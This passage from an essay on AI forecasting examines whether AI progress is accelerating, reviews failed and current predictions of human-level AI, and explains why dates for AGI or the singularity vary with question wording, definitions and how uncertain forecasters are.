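Epoch's public index shows no second change of this kind, since the best score has kept rising by roughly 15 points a year. Epoch may have missed an acceleration because Anthropic's strongest models were unreleased. Or Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, which would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes the rivals' models. In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued for a less dramatic reading in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interpreting OpenAI's results on real research tasks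 as flat. His reading is compatible with METR's finding, because real research is much harder to specify and check than the tasks in Anthropic's index.

### Results that would count for or against a jump

A single model that came more than a year early would be strong evidence for a jump if outsiders had tested it on a measure without a pass mark and its successors kept the lead. The successors matter because a company can get one unusually strong model by spending unusually heavily on it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI released figures for how the perplexity of its models has improved, and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model does about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The figures could help show whether there has been a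 jump, because perplexity changes smoothly and has no pass mark, but they are self-reported and don't directly measure a model's research ability.

The feedback Good described would instead make the pace keep rising. The pace of Epoch's index nearly doubled around April 2024, and the pace of Anthropic's nearly doubled around October 2025, about 18 months later. The two are different series, and AI assistance probably had little to do with the first change. If the pace doubles again before about April 2027, the interval between doublings will have shortened, as it would under Good's feedback. A pace that stayed at twice the old level would look more like the single gain in Hanson's argument, and a return to the old level would suggest that something temporary had caused the rise.

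We can also use Anthropic's two measures together to test the main argument for gradual change. If Claude comes to lead 80% of the company's research while its models still improve at only twice the old pace, that would be strong evidence that the remaining human work, or the wait for experiments, limits overall progress. If the pace instead rises roughly in step with the share that Claude leads, the argument for gradual change will be much weaker. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the current one.

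## Can a single year be forecast?

Measurements of AI progress show how fast capability is rising, but dating the singularity also requires knowing how much further capability has to rise, and nobody has measured that. People have predicted specific years anyway, and enough of those years have passed for us to check the predictions.

### Years that have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, a web page of collected forecasts, also lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and a 1988 forecast by Hans Moravec for 2010. All three dates passed without such machines. Vinge's forecast, which runs from 2005 to 2030, is still open. Yudkowsky once used the slogan "Singularity 2005", but he said the year was a target and not a prediction. That distinction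 is fair, though people may well take a slogan with a year in it for a forecast.

Famous failed predictions make the record of AI forecasting look worse than it is. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many old predictions to their sources. He found that hype about human-level AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much of it there was. In the earliest survey he knew of, from 1973, almost none of the computer scientists expected human-level machines within twenty years, and none were built in that time.

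Failed forecasts also made researchers more cautious about making predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that overpromising gave AI researchers a bad reputation during the "AI winters", after which academics came to prefer rigorous results to predictions. It adds that researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon. This caution protects researchers' reputations, but it doesn't make late dates more accurate than early ones.

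### Ninety-five predictions

In the best-known study of past AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions that two colleagues had collected, dating from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-like mental abilities.

The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If somebody gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's prediction. Some people had predicted only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, and he used their dates without adjustment because there were about as many of each. He also had to decide what people meant by phrases like "during this century". Another reader could have chosen different years for some of the 95 predictions, and Armstrong and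 Sotala published their data so that others could make their own estimates.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, made in 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert and 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. The paper concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had a column for the method behind each prediction, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry in the method column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on an expert's intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had counted those 62 predictions as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Five people, including Good, Kurzweil and Moravec,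 were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
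| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot, although each is small. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more about it or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that work. The table doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

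Armstrong and Sotala also compared the current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found an "uncanny similarity" in how far ahead they looked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be mostly ones that looked only a short way ahead.

The popular explanation for the clustering around twenty years is that this forecast suits researchers, who can claim to be working on something important and will probably retire before anyone can prove them wrong. Muehlhauser suggests instead that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years feels like the soonest they can reasonably say, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. He judged by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar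 year.

We also have good reason to expect experts to be bad at this task, whatever their motives. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts do well on repeated problems where they soon find out whether they were right, such as estimating how long a familiar kind of project will take. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and most forecasters never learn how good their guess was. The predictions aren't independent either. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of a similar collection to the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

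### Do people choose dates within their own lifetimes?

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007, drawing on Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had listed people who publicly predicted that we would copy human minds into computers, and found that each person's date was around when they would turn seventy. If forecasters do this, we can infer roughly when they were born from their dates, but learn very little about AI.

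AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that the data behind Maes's finding no longer exist, so nobody can check it. Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen in that window.

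AI Impacts used a different test. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were eighty, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10. Age and predicted wait would then have a correlation of −1, but the actual correlation was −0.017.

A weaker claim, that many people expect AI within their lifetimes, fits the data better but shows much less. A 35-year-old who says AI is twenty years away will probably live to see that year, whatever their reasons for choosing it. The original law may still hold for copying minds into computers. AI Impacts points out that this technology might save the forecaster's life, which human-level AI wouldn't obviously do.

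### What forecasters expect now

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast puts the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50%.

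| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Grace (2022) observed in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the forecast date hardly moved in the first six years, so the wait became shorter as time passed. Over the next two years, the date moved 17 years earlier. This is the opposite of the slippage that Muehlhauser saw in older predictions, and it followed the release of chatbots that surprised many in the respondents' profession. Anyone who expects next year's survey to move the date earlier again, and thinks that change will be right, already has reason to move their own date earlier.

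AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, when they were about 21 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey went to 19,874 email addresses, that about 10% of the recipients replied, and that 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications and those companies now publish less.

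The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel the same questions repeatedly, so changes in the answers are less likely to come from a change in who replied. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as a series of monthly surveys about AI's future capabilities, how widely people will use it, and its effects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets a demanding definition of AGI as AI that is better than a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events.

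Because the 2050 estimate is conditional, someone who holds both of the experts' median views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of only 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Without the condition, the year by which they give AGI an even chance is later than 2050, so a headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would be wrong.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions, expect much earlier dates. In July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus defines each event by a set of tests. Those for the first general AI system include passing a long conversational test against suspicious judges and assembling a complicated model car. A machine could pass all the tests long before it could do every human task more cheaply than a person.

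The AI Futures Project, a small research group, put a year in the title of its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By late 2025 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was estimating about 2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires about seven doublings, which would take roughly two and a half years at that pace and four years at the older pace of seven months per doubling. A small revision to the growth rate can therefore change a near-term forecast by a year or more.

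*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of these methods, found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. The dates are still for different events:

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | A general AI system passes harder tests | October 2032 |
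| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

None of these events is the singularity. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. For a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, such as a tenfold one, the median chances were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. On these estimates, if high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2042, a jump by 2044 would be unlikely, and the chance of superintelligence would reach 50% sometime between 2044 and 2072.

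### The same people, asked differently

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and the other half for the probability that it will happen by a given year. A person with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both questions, but the two halves of the 2023 survey gave different answers. The table uses the median answers from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

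| Event | Wait according to people who named a year | Wait according to people who gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 20 years | 40 years |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 40 years | 50 years |

Reversing the question doubled the predicted wait for machines that can do every task, and changing "task" to "occupation" had a larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years in the latest survey, with forecasts of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

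The order of those dates makes little sense, because a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people imagine a surgeon or judge, with all the trust and responsibility of the job, while "task" makes them think of something small that a program might do. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a firm date in mind.

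Adamczewski combined the answers for tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey therefore gives a median of 2047 for tasks, 2116 for occupations and 2073 for the two combined. He found that the tasks result has received far more coverage than the occupations result, which makes researchers look surer of an early date than they were.

A median also hides how much the respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance that machines could do all human work by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Averaging the dates wouldn't help. When researchers named the year by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every occupation, a few enormous answers raised the mean wait to about 784,000 years.

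Even a correct average can mislead people about what the forecasters said. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would later say that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first reported it as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who felt sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers complained, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

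### Reasons to name a year

The best reason to name a year is that people can then check the forecast. Everyone could see in 1985 that Simon had been wrong, but nothing that happens next year could refute the claim that we are already in the singularity and that it is a smooth curve.

Yudkowsky has come to dislike naming particular years, which he called "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", because he feared that probabilities put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that there is no good evidence for this harm, and that it is nearly impossible to update one's beliefs without specific predictions to check. The commenter has the better argument, because a written forecast lets people correct a bad number instead of misremembering their intuition as having been right.

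Naming a year should also make people explain how they got it. Kurzweil published the steps behind 2045, so critics can change his doubling time and see how the date changes. But Muehlhauser complained that virtually no forecaster gave enough detail for someone else to find the number they disagreed about. When he changed someone's mind in conversation about one part of their reasoning, their date rarely moved. This suggests that some people start with a date and find reasons afterwards, and he wondered whether he did so himself.

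Planners need some idea of when human-level AI will arrive, because a government that expects it in five years should spend its money differently from one that expects it in fifty. They usually need to know the chance that it will arrive before some project is finished, which a forecast of a single year doesn't give.

### Nobody agrees on the event

A forecast of a particular year can be checked only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the researchers were all looking at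 the same systems in the same week. About a fifth of them would say that a prediction of AGI for 2026 had come true, and most of the rest would disagree.

A stricter definition helps, but then the date depends on its details. Muehlhauser suggested one in which a machine must match a median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. AI Impacts requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker. If the cost of running such a machine halved every year, it would take about 13 years to fall from 10,000 times the worker's cost to the worker's cost. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give dates about 13 years apart.

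Metaculus uses concrete tests to determine whether AGI exists. These are easy to check but may not measure what people cared about. The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel decide, which stays closer to what people mean by AGI, but the answer then depends partly on who is on the panel. Nobody has done either for the singularity, which has nine meanings.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

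The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more basic objection in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly affects history, and that we can't scientifically predict this growth because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that we can't predict the course of history, at least as far as new knowledge affects it. Popper thought this limit applied to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, so a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

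His argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. Anyone who could have predicted general relativity in full in 1900 would already have discovered it. This counts against any forecast that describes exactly how the first superintelligence will work.

We can forecast the timing of discoveries without knowing what they will be, because we can estimate how often they happen. For example, Davidson estimates that a famous mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. If that rate continues, mathematicians will solve about six out of every hundred such conjectures in the next ten years. Because this prediction could turn out to be wrong, it is an ordinary scientific forecast about the growth of knowledge.

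But we can't use the rate to predict when mathematicians will solve one particular conjecture. At 1 in 170 a year, the conjecture has an even chance of taking more than about 118 years to solve and a 10% chance of taking less than 18. We can still give each year a probability without contradicting Popper's argument, which helps explain why those probabilities should be spread over many years when the event depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

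How precisely we can date human-level AI depends on what is still needed to build it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but their predicted release dates are rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann Hypothesis as an example, and took its age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. A proof was claimed fourteen years later. If it survives checking, their hint was reasonable, but nobody could have used it to predict the year. We can hope to date human-level AI to within a few years if today's methods can reach it with more computing power and engineering, but not if it requires a fundamental breakthrough, as about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll believe.

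A single event can't show a probability to be wrong. Someone who gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 can claim to have been reasonable whatever happens. We can fix this by scoring many forecasts together. One common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who said 90% for an event that didn't happen gets a penalty of 0.81, while one who said 10% gets 0.01. Over dozens of questions, a good forecaster gets a lower total penalty than a lucky guesser.

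The singularity would test forecasts only once, and too late to be useful, so forecasters also need to predict nearer events. AI Impacts asks them when each of 39 specific tasks will become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. As the forecast dates for the tasks pass, we can learn whose judgement to trust before the predicted date of the singularity. A good record on narrow tasks is much better evidence of good judgement about superintelligence than a job title, though not a guarantee.

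### Disagreements about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that technical evidence can't settle these disputes, because people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about history. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly look, and whether new ideas will keep coming faster than new obstacles. If ideas come faster, the feedback leads to a singularity. If obstacles come faster, progress stagnates, and if both come at the same rate, progress continues steadily.

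In their long argument, Kurzweil and Modis agree that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves. Kurzweil has said that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The forecast of a singularity in 2045 depends on that judgement. Sceptics can get it wrong too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put the figure for the United States at about 92% and still rising.

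They also suspect that surveys reflect the assumptions of people who expect a singularity. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But only 31% of the people contacted replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised. The criticism is fair for that survey but much weaker for those by AI Impacts, which invites everyone it can reach who has published at several leading venues, although people with strong views may still be more likely to reply.

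Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the answers to their questions are not open to scientific proof. Economists have tried to measure whether ideas are getting harder to find, and one estimate Fisher and Severini cite is that research productivity halves about every 13 years. METR and Epoch AI have measured whether AI progress is speeding up. Neither kind of evidence proves what will happen next, but a few more years of it should change minds in both camps. Fisher and Severini are right that every date includes a judgement about whether some past pattern will continue, and knowing how a neural network works doesn't make someone an expert on that.

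They also point out that belief in a coming AGI can help to bring it about. If companies and governments think AGI is inevitable, each will want to build it first, so they will spend more and hurry. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". Predicting an eclipse doesn't change when it happens, but a respected forecast of AGI in 2028 might attract enough money to bring the date forward, or frighten governments enough to delay it, so the forecaster would also have to predict how people react to the forecast.

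### Two forecasts with the same year

Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give 2042 as their median date for human-level AI, a wait of 16 years. Anna thinks that only engineering remains. Ben thinks that today's methods might be almost enough, or might need a breakthrough that takes generations. We can describe both forecasts with one formula:

chance of AI by year *y* = Φ( ln((*y* − 2026)/16) / *s* )

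Here Φ gives the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point, and *s* measures how uncertain the forecaster is. Anna's *s* is 0.25 and Ben's is 1.25.

| AI by | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | less than 0.1% | 13% |
| 2036 | 3% | 35% |
| 2042 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 95% | 63% |
| 2100 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 2178 | almost 100% | 96% |

Anna and Ben both give 2042, but they differ on how likely much earlier or later dates are. Suppose a government needs until 2036 to set up a system for testing dangerous AI. It will almost certainly finish in time if Anna is right, but there is about one chance in three that it will be too late if Ben is right. Ben also gives a 4% chance that human-level AI comes after 2178, which Anna rules out.

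Neither forecaster has much confidence in the exact year. Anna gives 2042 a chance of about 10%, and Ben gives it about 2%. Ben could also have named a different year without changing his beliefs. His median is 2042, but his single most likely year is 2029, and his average is 2061 because the small chance of a very long wait pulls it up. A journalist who asked when Ben "expects" AI could correctly report any of the three. *AI 2027* led to this kind of confusion. Adamczewski recommends giving two years instead, such as those by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%. For Anna those are 2039 and 2046, and for Ben they are 2032 and 2072.

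The difference in spread also affects how the forecasts change over time. If 2036 comes without human-level AI, and neither forecaster has learned anything else, Anna's median is still 2042. Ben has to drop the 35% probability he had placed on earlier years, which moves his median to 2054. His median was 16 years away in 2026 and is now 18 years away, although he has followed his original forecast exactly. To an outsider he looks just like the researcher who keeps saying that AI is twenty years off to protect a career. Armstrong and Sotala could not tell those two people apart, because they had reduced every forecast to a single year.
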